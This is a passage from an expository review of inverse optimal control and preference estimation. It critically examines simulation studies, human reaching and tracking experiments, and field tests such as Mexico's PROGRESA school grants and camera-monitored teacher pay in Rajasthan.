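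Jin and colleagues get a stronger result if the quadratic terms are known and only the linear ones are unknown. One exact observation then gives all the information about the costs that behaviour can provide, and every cost function that fits it predicts the right action at every state, though these cost functions can still differ. For example, one person might want the cursor one unit to the left of the target, while another wants it on the target but likes moving it left. Their costs are (x + u + 1)² + u² and (x + u)² + (u + 1)², where x is the cursor's position relative to the target and u is the move. If they plan one step ahead, they make the same move from every position, such as half a unit left from the target. If they plan two steps ahead, the first moves 0.6 units left from the target and the second only 0.2. The guarantee holds only while the planning horizon stays the same.

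### A change of planning horizon

Jin and colleagues' main simulation tests the effect of changing the horizon. A controller pushes an object towards a target, and the state consists of the object's position and speed. The cost of effort is known, but the three coefficients for position, speed and their product are unknown. With two numbers in the state and one in the action, the counting condition allows only two unknowns, so the record can't determine the true costs.

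The controller plans ten steps ahead, and the analyst sees eight of its decisions. The researchers then shorten the horizon to four steps and to two, and compare predicted with actual first actions at 1,000 new states. Shortening the horizon changes the controller's behaviour a lot. For each unit of distance from the target, it pushes back with a strength of about 3.7 when planning ten steps ahead, 3.1 with four steps and 1.9 with two.

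The table gives the mean errors of three methods. In the noisy version, the researchers added random errors to the recorded actions, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the actions' typical size.

| Method | Horizon 4, exact data | Horizon 2, exact data | Horizon 4, noisy data | Horizon 2, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered cost, assuming replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Recovered cost, assuming a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
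| Direct policy fitting | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

Direct policy fitting is behaviour cloning with a linear rule. With exact data it recovers the controller's true rule, so all of its error comes from changing the horizon from ten. Recovering a cost function therefore has an advantage only when conditions change.

With exact data, the recovered coefficients differed from the true ones by 0.24, about 11% of their overall size. The true costs would have predicted every action correctly, so the remaining errors of 0.16 and 0.38 are due to the ambiguity. The recovered cost function was still close enough to the true one to predict much better than the fitted policy.

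The method in the middle row wrongly treats the eight decisions as successive steps of a single eight-step plan, in which the controller looks less far ahead at each step. With exact data, its errors are about twice those of the correct method, though still less than half those of policy fitting. It also can't reproduce the recorded actions, and an analyst would see from its typical error of 0.07 on them that something was wrong. With noisy data, this error would be easy to miss because the added noise is larger, at about 0.11.

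With noise, the wrong method did about as well as the right one, and the right one did slightly better than it had without noise. Noise doesn't make a record more informative, so the improvement was probably luck. Several cost functions fit almost equally well, and a small disturbance can move the search from one to another. The comparison also uses only one system, one true cost function and one starting point, so small differences in the table mean little.

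The analyst also knew the old and new planning horizons. Nobody can observe how far ahead a person plans, and the cursor example shows that a wrong guess about it changes the recovered cost.

### Noise and overlapping cost terms

Noise can affect recovered weights much more than predicted behaviour, especially when the candidate costs are similar. Suppose an analyst thinks a viewer balances two aims, one best served by two hours of television and the other by 2.1 hours. If the costs rise equally steeply on either side of these values, a viewer who weights the two aims equally will watch for 2.05 hours. A three-minute recording error can then make the analyst conclude that the viewer cares about only one aim, although the predicted viewing time would be wrong by only three minutes.

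The simulation in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* shows the same problem in a reaching movement. A two-joint arm moves to a target in 1.2 seconds, minimising a weighted sum of five costs, such as joint speed, torque and jerk (how fast acceleration changes). The researchers added 0.1° to 10° of noise to each joint's recorded angles and tried to recover the weights. The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise. The weights were usually close to the true ones, but at some noise levels they were clearly wrong even though the movement was right. The researchers attribute this to overlap between candidate costs, such as joint speed and jerk, and suggest using more than one movement to prevent it.

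Their method searches for the weights and the best movement together, choosing the movement closest to the recorded one among those that satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. It took 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for the two-level method.

Inverse KKT methods check the optimality conditions on the recorded movement and are much more sensitive to noise. In an earlier study of a similar arm, noise of only 0.1° caused large errors in both weights and movements. One likely reason is that costs such as jerk depend on very small differences between successive positions. If a researcher records angles every hundredth of a second and calculates jerk directly from them, random errors of 0.1° produce errors in jerk of about 450,000 degrees per second cubed, while the jerk in a smooth 90° reach of this duration peaks at about 3,000.

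Aswani, Shen and Siddiq proved in 2018 that this approach is statistically inconsistent when the data are noisy, which means its estimates may not approach the right answer however much data is used.

### When the candidate costs cannot explain the behaviour

Sometimes no weighting of the candidate costs would produce the recorded behaviour. Most methods still return weights, so an analyst needs a separate test of the candidate list. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the distance from the recorded behaviour to the nearest behaviour that is optimal under any weighting. If this distance is larger than measurement error could explain, the analyst should change the list.

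An earlier example had two candidate costs for an evening of x hours of television, (x − 4)² for not finishing the story and x² for tiredness. Any length from zero to four hours is optimal under some weighting of the two. A five-hour evening is an hour outside this range, so these costs can't explain it unless the recording could be wrong by an hour.

The exact distance is usually hard to compute because the search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Bečanović and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound, which is enough to reject a list. They tested this on 100 noisy versions of a point that the candidate costs couldn't explain. The true average distance was 4.09 and the lower bound was 3.78, which was high enough to reject the list correctly. The two-level method also found a distance of 4.09. Inverse KKT chose weights whose predictions were 6.98 away on average,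 about 70% further than necessary.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the list is right. In the television example, any single evening with up to four hours of viewing passes, whatever the viewer's real reasons. The test is harder to pass if one set of weights has to explain several evenings.

### What statistical consistency guarantees

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches its target as the amount of data grows. In inverse optimal control the target may be the cost function or only the behaviour. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, prove consistency for behaviour. They assume that the dynamics are known, that the person optimises exactly, and that the cost is a weighted sum of known terms. For any candidate cost function c and total future cost V, define

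excess(s, a) = c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

If V is the lowest achievable total cost, this is the excess cost of action a over the best action. The method chooses c and V to minimise the excess for the recorded actions while keeping it non-negative for every action. Setting all costs to zero would achieve this trivially, so the method also requires the excess, summed over all states and actions, to be at least 1. Approximating V with a polynomial makes the problem convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

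They prove that the average excess of the person's actions under the estimated costs falls to zero as the number of trajectories and the degree of the polynomials increase, so the person's behaviour becomes optimal for the estimated cost function. If the behaviour is optimal for only one cost function, apart from its scale, the estimate also converges to the true one. Otherwise it may not. If Anna and Ben from the earlier example optimised exactly, both would stop every evening, and a consistent method could keep returning Ben's costs for Anna, however many of her evenings it was given.

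The paper points out that behaviour cloning is also consistent for the policy. This kind of consistency is therefore no reason to believe that the recovered costs are the person's own.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, a follow-up paper by Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), allows for noise in the recorded states and actions. Their method needs averages of powers of the states and actions, and noise biases these. For example, if recorded distances contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared distance will be about 0.25 too high even in a very large sample. The method corrects for this using the noise distribution, which the analyst has to know, perhaps from calibrating a sensor. They conclude that the estimated cost function converges to the true one, but their theorem shows only that the excess vanishes.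 Convergence to the true cost function would also require that function to be identifiable.

In their simulations, the recovered costs were close to the true ones. For 100 random cost functions in a noisy linear system, the errors in the two weights they report had standard deviations of about 0.007 and 0.012, with the weights scaled so that the squares of all three sum to 1. In a simulated heating system, the average error fell to about 0.02 with 512 trajectories at each of three noise levels. Beyond that, more data did not help because the polynomials were only approximate, but polynomials of higher degree reduced the error further.

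The linear test was easier than Jin and colleagues' in one important way, because its costs included position, speed and effort but not the product of position and speed. Once the scale is fixed, two unknowns remain, and the two numbers in the control rule are enough to determine them. The recovery was accurate partly because the researchers had set the product's coefficient to zero in the method instead of estimating it.

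The 2025 paper also compares a recovered cost function with behaviour cloning on a pendulum-balancing task. The training data came from pendulums with slightly different dynamics from those the method assumed, and the test began further from upright than any of the training runs. The controller that used the recovered costs did better than the cloned one and behaved much like a controller with the true costs. However, it also had an approximate model of the pendulum's dynamics, which the clone lacked, so the test doesn't show how much of its advantage came from knowing the costs.

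## Laboratory experiments on movement and tracking

In a laboratory, researchers can study real people while keeping some of the advantages of a simulation. They know the dynamics fairly well, because they can measure an arm or build the steering wheel. They can also set the task, repeat it many times, and change one condition at a time. Short, repeated trials are unlike ordinary life, so *Computational elements of natural vision* recommends longer sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes as a compromise.

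Researchers don't know the whole cost function, so they can only check the recovered costs indirectly, for example by predicting movements under new conditions or by measuring part of the model in another way.

### Weighted sums of candidate costs

Most of these studies assume that a person minimises a weighted sum of candidate costs, such as effort, jerkiness and time. In 2010 Katja Mombaur, Anh Truong and Jean-Paul Laumond applied the two-level method to the paths people take when they walk, so that humanoid robots could take similar ones. Their 2011 paper, *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Human Motion Modeling*, presents the approach as a way to transfer human motion to robots more generally.

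*Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) used the same method to find out what people minimise when they reach. When someone reaches for a point, costs as different as the jerkiness of the hand's path and the rate of change of joint torques predict almost the same movement. The researchers therefore asked 20 people to look at a tall vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch it at any height. In this task, the candidate costs predict different heights and differently curved paths. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures.

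For each person, the researchers looked for one set of weights on eight candidate costs that would reproduce the average movement from all five postures. On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the total cost and the smoothness of the joints' motion about 35%. The average error in the predicted paths ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm, depending on the person.

Two people touched the bar at widely varying heights, and the method found no energy cost for them. Berret and colleagues suggest that these two were minimising something else. But the method used each person's average movement, and the average of erratic movements may not be optimal for anything the person cares about. Poor fit didn't distinguish these two from the other participants, because someone else had the largest error.

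The researchers then fixed the weights of energy and joint acceleration at ten to one for everyone, and compared this mixture with energy alone and joint acceleration alone. From two of the starting postures, joint acceleration alone predicted paths that curved the wrong way, while energy alone exaggerated the curve. The mixture predicted the paths best overall, but joint acceleration alone better predicted where people touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 cm compared with 8 cm for the mixture. The comparison was also biased towards the mixture, because the researchers had chosen its components and their ratio using the same movements.

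In another reaching experiment, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* found that mixing costs made little difference. The best mixture had an average error of 5.5 cm, which was not significantly different from the 6.2 cm error of a cost that depended only on the arm's motion. Energy alone did worst, at 15.5 cm. A fitted mixture should do at least as well as any single cost in it, because the other weights can be zero, so a small improvement is weak evidence that people combine costs.

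### Different answers from the same movements

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed Berret and colleagues' recordings and allowed the weights to change during a movement. People might, for instance, care more about precision near the end. The researchers divided each movement into sections, each with its own weights on seven candidate costs. For each starting posture, they fitted the weights to ten movements by one person, then predicted that person's other ten movements and 20 by a second person. The table gives the typical error in the joint angles.

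| Sections | Movements used for fitting | Same person's other movements | Second person's movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Using six sections instead of one reduced the error on new movements by about 30%, so the extra weights did more than fit noise. Using eight reduced the error slightly further for the first person but not for the second. The researchers tested only movements that started from postures they had used for fitting, and they compared the results only with fixed weights. Replaying the average of the ten training movements requires no cost function and might have predicted the new ones just as well.

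Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to 15 people and asked whether a single cost function could explain everyone's movements. The average error was 9.6° with separate weights for each person and posture, and 12.5° with either one set per person or one set for everyone. Berret and colleagues' fixed weights gave an error of about 15.7°.

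The 2026 paper reports a 28% improvement for the shared cost function, but the correct figure is probably 20%. The paper's overall error of 11.2° appears to be a copying mistake, because the errors it lists for the five postures average 12.5°. Three-quarters of the improvement came from two of the postures.

The shared weights predicted well, which suggests that people's reaching movements have something in common. Personal weights predicted no better, so these results provide no evidence that the method can recover costs particular to one person.

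The weights could change at every other recorded time point. This gives seven weights for every four recorded joint angles, so the candidate costs hardly restrict the shape of a single movement. The shared version is much more restricted, because the same weights have to fit 75 movements.

In the 2026 analysis, joint acceleration was the main cost, especially at the start and end of a movement, and changes in torque mattered somewhat in the middle. Energy mattered little, although the 2011 analysis of the same experiment had suggested it was the largest cost. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that the earlier weights fit so poorly that many other combinations would have fit equally well. But the same argument applies to their own shared weights, which still have an error of 12.5°.

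The later analysis also left out jerk and added the speeds of the hand and joints to the candidates. It measured fit by joint angles and speeds, while the earlier one used the path of the fingertip, so the fixed weights were at a disadvantage in the 2026 comparison. An error of 15° at the shoulder would move the fingertip of a straight 70 cm arm by about 18 cm, but Berret and colleagues' path errors averaged only 3.6 cm. Differences in timing or opposite errors at the elbow might explain some of this gap, or the later researchers may not have reproduced the original model accurately.

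The simulated arm movements described earlier showed that overlapping candidate costs can make the weights uncertain even when the predicted movement is right. Both groups fitted the weights to recordings from all five starting postures. Researchers could use the same recordings for a stronger test by fitting the weights to four postures and predicting the movements from the fifth.

The results of walking studies also depend on what the researchers count as an observation. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) considers 15 candidate cost functions for how the body divides work among muscles, and tests the weights recovered from one person's leg on another person's. The muscle forces it treats as observed come from a model that estimates force from the muscles' electrical activity, so errors in that model could change the recovered weights.

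*Walking speeds are lower for short distance and turning locomotion* infers the energy cost of turning and changing speed for people with prosthetic legs, by finding the values that best explain the speeds they choose. Other experiments have directly measured the energy people use for such movements. Similar measurements in prosthesis users could show whether energy alone explains their speeds, or whether they also slow down for another reason, such as fear of falling.

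### Poor vision or costly effort

Inga, Köpf and colleagues, in *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, looked for differences between people. Five participants used a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving reference for 90 seconds. The researchers considered three quantities that participants might be minimising: the distance from the reference, the speed of the wheel and the torque applied to it.

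Three people had weights of 23 to 29 on distance relative to torque, and the other two had weights of 14 to 15. Using weights from the other group increased a person's prediction error by 12% to 41%. But within each group, the weights were almost interchangeable, and for three of the five people someone else's weights fit slightly better than their own.

Inga and colleagues conclude that the first group was more skilled, but a higher weight on distance is supposed to mean that someone cares more about accuracy. Their model also assumes that everyone sees the reference perfectly, so a lag caused by poor vision would look like a low concern for accuracy.

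A simple tracking task shows why these explanations are hard to separate. At each time step, a target on a screen jumps left or right by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1, and a person follows it with a cursor.

Dora doesn't mind effort but sees the target poorly, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1.4. Because each glimpse is unreliable, her best estimate of the target's position is halfway between her old estimate and what she now sees. She keeps the cursor on her estimate, so on average the cursor closes half its gap to the target.

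Emil sees the target perfectly but dislikes effort. His cost in each step is

(remaining distance)² + 2 × (movement of the cursor)²

and the policy that minimises his long-run cost also closes half the gap in each step. After the target jumps, the two cursors therefore lag by the same amount on average.

Dora's cursor also jitters, because her visual errors move it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.7. Emil's cursor does not jitter if his hand is steady. But if his hand adds random errors of the same size, the two records are statistically identical.

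Making the target easier to see would distinguish Dora from Emil. If Dora's visual errors were half as large, she would close 73% of the gap in each step, while Emil would still close half. When someone has both an unsteady hand and imperfect vision, even one condition may be informative, because as long as they can see the cursor, how quickly they correct their own hand slips depends on how much they want to avoid effort and not on how well they see the target.

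In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) use the positions of the target and cursor to estimate a person's visual uncertainty, hand variability and cost of effort together. They also estimate how the person believes the target moves, which may differ from how it really moves. They cannot directly observe what the person sees or believes.

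For each candidate set of parameters θ, the method calculates the best way to estimate the target's position and the best way to move. It then computes the probability of the record x₁, …, x_T one step at a time:

p(x₁, …, x_T | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | x₁, θ) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ) × …

At each step the method keeps a probability distribution over what the person currently believes. It uses this distribution to predict the next positions, then updates the distribution using the observed positions. These calculations are exact if the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed.

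In simulations, estimates of visual uncertainty from two minutes of tracking fell between about 20% below and 30% above the true value. Models that left out the cost of effort overestimated visual uncertainty, because they attributed the extra lag to vision.

Straub and Rothkopf also analysed earlier recordings of three people tracking a blurred spot at six levels of contrast. They assumed that the penalty on effort and the variability of hand movements were the same at every level. The same people had taken a standard vision test in which they compared the positions of the same spots without tracking them, so the researchers could check the visual part of the model against a separate measurement.

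At the five higher contrasts, the visual uncertainty inferred from tracking averaged 2.39 times the value from the vision test. A model that considered only vision gave 3.46 times the test value. At the lowest contrast, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87. The paper originally reported ratios of 1.20 and 1.73 for the higher contrasts, but Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided.

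The researchers say the correction doesn't change their conclusions qualitatively, and the model with effort is still closer to the vision test. But the original ratio of 1.20 suggested that the model had nearly separated vision from other influences, and the corrected ratio of 2.39 does not. Established vision tests also disagree with one another, which might explain part of the difference. If the model attributes some other source of lag or jitter to vision, its estimate of the effort cost, which the researchers did not measure separately, may also be wrong.

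The model did better at predicting behaviour under new conditions. In another set of recordings, three people used a finger to follow a target that moved with five different levels of unpredictability. Straub and Rothkopf fitted their models to four of the levels and predicted behaviour at the fifth. The model that included effort costs and allowed for people's mistaken beliefs predicted best and gave the most consistent estimates of visual uncertainty. The other models were simpler versions of it, so the result supports including effort and beliefs but doesn't show that a cost function predicts better than a flexible generative model.

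*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a jointed arm, by approximating them as linear around each point of the recorded trajectory. The paper tested the extended method only on simulated behaviour, using 100 parameter sets for each of four tasks and 50 trajectories per set. The table compares the extended method's median errors with those of a maximum-causal-entropy method that ignores imperfect vision.

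| Simulated task | New method | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

These errors cover both costs and noise levels. Maximum-causal-entropy methods normally estimate only costs, so the comparison favours the new method. The simulated agents also chose their actions the way the new method assumes.

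A fifth simulation separates two possible reasons for the same movement. An agent has to reach a target in a room but can see its own position clearly only near a light. It goes to the light first and then to the target, either because it needs the light to find its way or because being near the light is itself one of its goals.

The researchers simulated 100 trajectories of an agent that needed light to see but did not like it for its own sake. The new method correctly attributed the agent's detour to the lit side of the room to poor vision, while the maximum-causal-entropy method inferred a liking for that side. That mistake would matter if someone gave the agent a reliable map, because the agent would no longer need the light and would go straight to the target.

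### The person's own model of the task

*Inverse rational control* infers both the costs and the model of the world that make someone's behaviour optimal from their own point of view. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a version for tasks such as steering through a virtual world. The lunar lander study described earlier had to assume known rewards to infer people's beliefs. Here both rewards and beliefs are unknown, and Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has no unique answer in general. They make it manageable by assuming that the person or animal knows the basic structure of the task and may be wrong only about certain numbers, such as how noisy its own movements are.

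The method first trains a neural network on many versions of the task, with different dynamics, noise levels and rewards. The network receives each version's parameters as inputs, so it learns a nearly optimal policy for each version. The method then searches for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable, without solving the control problem again for each guess. Since the researcher can't see what the animal saw, the method fills in the most probable observation at each step. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues instead average over the possible observations.

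The main test used simulated agents in a task that neuroscientists give to animals. A target called a firefly flashes briefly in a virtual world, and the agent must travel to that spot and stop close enough to earn a reward. The agent has only noisy visual information about its own motion, so it can't be sure how far it has gone.

Daptardar and colleagues gave each agent its own assumptions and rewards. Their method recovered these about as accurately as the limited data allowed, whether the agent moved along a line or on a plane. They note, however, that fitting a real animal's behaviour wouldn't establish that its policy belongs to the family they considered.

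Measuring some of the unknowns in a separate task would leave fewer for the method to infer. *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression* uses two joystick tasks. In the first, people respond as soon as a car moves. In the second, they drive a virtual car to a stop line as quickly as possible without crossing it. If someone drives slowly in the second task but responds as quickly as others in the first, slow reactions probably don't explain the slow driving.

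Changing the reward can also help to distinguish between explanations of the same behaviour. An animal that keeps stopping a little short of the firefly might overestimate how far it has travelled, or it might find the last part of the journey not worth the effort. A larger reward should make it go further if effort is the reason, but if it believes it has already arrived, it has little reason to change where it stops.

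## Field studies in which incentives changed

Governments and employers also change people's incentives, usually with higher stakes than in a laboratory. When they do this for a randomly chosen group, researchers can check whether preferences estimated under the old incentives predict behaviour under the new ones.

### Patterns that depend on a policy

Suppose a streaming service gives a free month to anyone who starts 20 episodes in a calendar month. Its records will show that viewers who have started 17 episodes by the last evening watch a lot that night, while viewers who have started four do not. A model fitted to these records could predict next month's viewing very well. But if the service ends the offer, the rush on the last evening will stop and the model will keep predicting it.

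This problem is the basis of the *Lucas critique*, Robert Lucas's argument for structural models. People respond to the policy they face, so a pattern in their behaviour may last only as long as the policy does. Their preferences, such as how much they enjoy an episode or value a free month, should be a better guide to how they will behave under a new policy, if those preferences are stable and the analyst has estimated them correctly.

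Researchers can test both approaches by estimating preferences without data from the new policy, then comparing its predicted effect with what happens. For example, a firm offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire in 1982. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise later fitted models to data from before the offer and compared the models' forecasts with the actual departures. A model in which workers plan ahead forecast departures more accurately than a purely statistical one, as Todd and Wolpin (2003) recount in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*.

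A randomised experiment tests a model's forecast more strictly than a comparison over time, in which something else may have changed along with the policy. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a large forecast error probably comes from the model. Todd and Wolpin (2023) review such studies in *The Best of Both Worlds* and trace the method to Wise, who in 1985 used the choices of families without a rent subsidy to predict the effect of offering one.

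### Paying Mexican families to send children to school

In 1997 the Mexican government started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The grants began in third grade and were largest in grades seven to nine, when children could earn more by working. With some smaller payments, they came to about a quarter of the average family's income. The government randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait as controls.

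In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, do paid work. A couple with three children aged 12 to 15 has 54 possible combinations of choices.

The couple's utility depends on household consumption, which equals the parents' income plus any wages their children earn, because the model allows no saving or borrowing. It also depends on how many children they have, how much schooling the children have completed, and how many children are at home to help. Sending a child to secondary school further lowers utility by an amount that varies with the school's distance from the village. Sending a child who has fallen behind also lowers utility. The model includes three types of family with different tastes, and random shocks to tastes and income each year. Parents consider the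 future consequences of each choice, so this is a dynamic discrete choice model.

School was free, and nobody in the estimation sample had received a grant. Todd and Wolpin used differences in what children could earn to predict how families would respond to a grant. A family that sends a child to school gives up the child's wage, so a lower wage makes school cheaper, as a grant does.

They explain this with the example of a family that has one child and considers only the current year. If the child's wage is w and the grant is b, the family gives up w − b by choosing school. Suppose families value a year of school at 6,000 pesos on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000. Where children can earn 6,000 pesos, half of them attend school. Where they can earn 4,000, 69% do. An analyst who compares the two places can predict that a grant of 2,000 pesos would raise attendance from 50% to 69%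 where the wage is 6,000.

This comparison assumes that parents in high-wage places value school as much as parents elsewhere. In the full model, wages depend partly on the distance to the nearest city, which Todd and Wolpin assume has no direct effect on how parents value their children's time. They also observed few wages, because only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay. The model implies that the average wage available to children was about a third of what working children earned.

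An analyst can sometimes make this kind of prediction without estimating a utility function. A family with an income of 12,000 pesos and a child who could earn 6,000 might be offered a grant of 2,000 if the child attends school. It could then consume 14,000 if the child attends or 18,000 if the child works. A family with an income of 14,000 and a child who could earn 4,000 has the same two options without a grant. Todd and Wolpin describe in their review a method that predicts the effect of a welfare programme by matching families in this way. The method works only for programmes with a simple structure.

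### Predicted and measured effects

Todd and Wolpin estimated the model using data from landless families in the control villages and from similar families in the grant villages before payments began. They then predicted attendance in the grant villages once the grants were paid. Among children aged 12 to 15, the predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rates, about 75% for girls and 77% for boys.

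The change in attendance is a harder test of the model. For girls in the villages that were about to receive grants, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the comparison used. For boys it predicted a similar rise, but the measured effects were smaller and usually not statistically significant.

The 10.1-point figure is the difference between the predicted rate with grants and the actual rate without them. The model tended to predict attendance without grants a few points too low, so the rise between its own two predictions was probably larger than 10.1 points. The model's close match with attendance after the grants may therefore reflect two errors that partly cancelled out.

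The model's predictions were least accurate for children who had fallen behind but had completed sixth grade. It overestimated attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the measured effects for these groups were imprecise. These errors matter because many children in these villages left school after sixth grade, just before the grants reached their highest levels.

*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the published version of the study, concludes that the predicted effects track the experimental ones. The working paper's results support this conclusion better for girls than for boys.

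### Whether a grant counts the same as a wage

Todd and Wolpin's method assumes that a peso of grant has the same effect on a family's decision as a peso off the child's wage. Data from the control villages can't test this, because no family there received a grant. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used data from both groups of villages, which let them estimate the two effects separately for boys aged 10 to 16. In their model, the advantage of school over work is

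δ(γg − w) + other terms

where g is the grant, w is the wage and δ is the weight on wages. Todd and Wolpin's assumption is that γ equals 1. Attanasio and colleagues estimated it at about 4, and a statistical test clearly rejected a value of 1. Because the model is nonlinear, the effects on enrolment differed by less than a factor of four. The model predicted that the grants would raise boys' enrolment by 4.7 points, while a comparable fall in wages would raise it by about 2.

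The experiment found an average rise of about 5 points. The researchers had used the villages with grants to fit the model, so the 4.7-point estimate wasn't an independent forecast. When they fitted a version with γ = 1 to the control villages alone, it predicted only 3.1 points. The gap widened when they allowed for the programme's effect on child wages, which rose by about 6% as fewer children looked for work.

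One possible reason for the larger effect of grants is that PROGRESA paid mothers, while a child's wages might go to the child or the father. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) found evidence that supports this explanation in a study of food spending in Mexican cities. Households usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer, so the researchers' model predicted that the programme would lower this share, but it rose. Estimates of how spending varied with income also changed after the programme began, except in households headed by single women. A utility function fitted to a whole household may therefore describe a bargain between its members rather than what any one of them wants.

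Other possible explanations are that an extra peso is worth more to a family when its child is at school than when the child is working, or that the programme makes attending school more rewarding in itself. In their review, Todd and Wolpin point out that Attanasio and colleagues' model is observationally equivalent to one in which the programme has no direct effect on utility. The estimate of γ alone therefore can't show why grants had a larger effect than wages.

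If grants do have a larger effect than wages, a method that treats them alike should predict too small a response. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that treating them alike may explain why Todd and Wolpin's model failed to predict the effect on boys, but that model predicted too large a response, so something else must have contributed to the error. The studies used different samples, and only Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents choose between several children.

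The two models differ on how much families value a grant, but both predict that moving money from primary to secondary grants would raise attendance at no extra cost. Nearly all younger children attended school anyway, so their grants had little effect on their own attendance. The government later piloted versions of this change.

### Paying teachers for the days they work

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied teachers at small village schools in Rajasthan, India, run by the charity Seva Mandir. Each school had one teacher, so it closed whenever that teacher was absent. In 57 randomly chosen schools, the charity provided a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. These teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 more for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools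 received a flat 1,000 rupees.

Researchers visited both groups unannounced once a month. Over 30 months, the absence rate was 21% in the schools with cameras and 42% in the others.

The researchers modelled each day as a choice between working and staying at home. A teacher stays at home if

L + ε > m × (value of attending)

where L is the average value of a day off, ε is a random change in that value, such as from illness, and m is the value of a rupee to the teacher. The value of attending, measured in rupees, is the difference that one more day's work makes to the rest of the month.

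To see how this value changes, suppose a day off is worth 20 rupees to a teacher on half of all mornings and 60 on the others. Once they have worked ten days, each further day pays 50 rupees, so they come in on the 20-rupee mornings. If they have worked nine days and three are left, including today, coming in earns nothing immediately but lets them earn 50 rupees on each of the last two days. That chance is worth 30 rupees on average, so they again come in on the 20-rupee mornings. With two days left, coming in is worth 15 rupees, which is less than a day off is worth on any morning, so they stay at home.

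If daily pay never changed, frequent attendance could mean either that a teacher values money highly or that they place little value on days off. The ten-day threshold helps separate these explanations because it changes the same teacher's reward for attending. A teacher too far below the threshold to reach it gains nothing by working on the last day of the month, but has a reason to work the next day, when a new month begins. Attendance rose at the start of the month for these teachers, but not for those who had already passed ten days.

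Supervisors might also have judged teachers by their monthly totals, which would produce a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the charity looked at attendance over a year or more and dismissed nobody during the study.

The estimated value of a day off reflects the teacher's taste for leisure, but also how much they enjoy teaching, want to avoid disappointing pupils and fear a reprimand. The model can't separate these motives, so it doesn't show how much of a teacher's attendance comes from motives they would call their own.

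### A good fit followed by a bad prediction

Most versions of the model used only data from teachers on the new pay scheme. The researchers then removed the financial incentive from the model and compared its predictions with attendance in the other schools.

The simplest version gave every teacher the same average value for a day off and treated each day's shock as independent. It predicted that teachers with the incentive would work 17.23 days a month, close to the actual average of 17.16. It predicted 1.31 days without the incentive, but the actual figure was 12.9.

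The simplest version of the model probably overestimated the effect of pay because it left out lasting shocks such as illness. A teacher who is ill for two weeks may miss the threshold and still be ill at the end of the month. The model counts those later absences as a response to the lack of reward.

Three more versions predicted too little attendance. A fifth, with lasting shocks and two types of teacher, predicted exactly 12.9 days, and three others came close. But the researchers had now used data from the comparison schools to help choose between versions, so the match was no longer a fully independent test.

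Duflo and colleagues take the same match as evidence both that the model is accurate and that the cameras had no effect apart from the pay. If the model exaggerated the effect of pay, that error could hide a real effect of the cameras.

After the researchers had estimated their model and written a first version of the paper, Seva Mandir changed the pay rule, which provided another test. Teachers now received 700 rupees for up to 12 days' work and 70 for each further day. Average attendance rose from 17.16 to 17.39 days, while the preferred versions of the model predicted between 17.8 and 20.2. They correctly predicted an increase, but a forecast of no change would have been closer than any of them.

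### How often such predictions succeed

The 2023 review by Todd and Wolpin lists 24 studies in its tables but gives no overall success rate. Twelve of the studies tested predictions on data not used for estimation. Some of these tests used a policy change or a different state instead of a randomised experiment.

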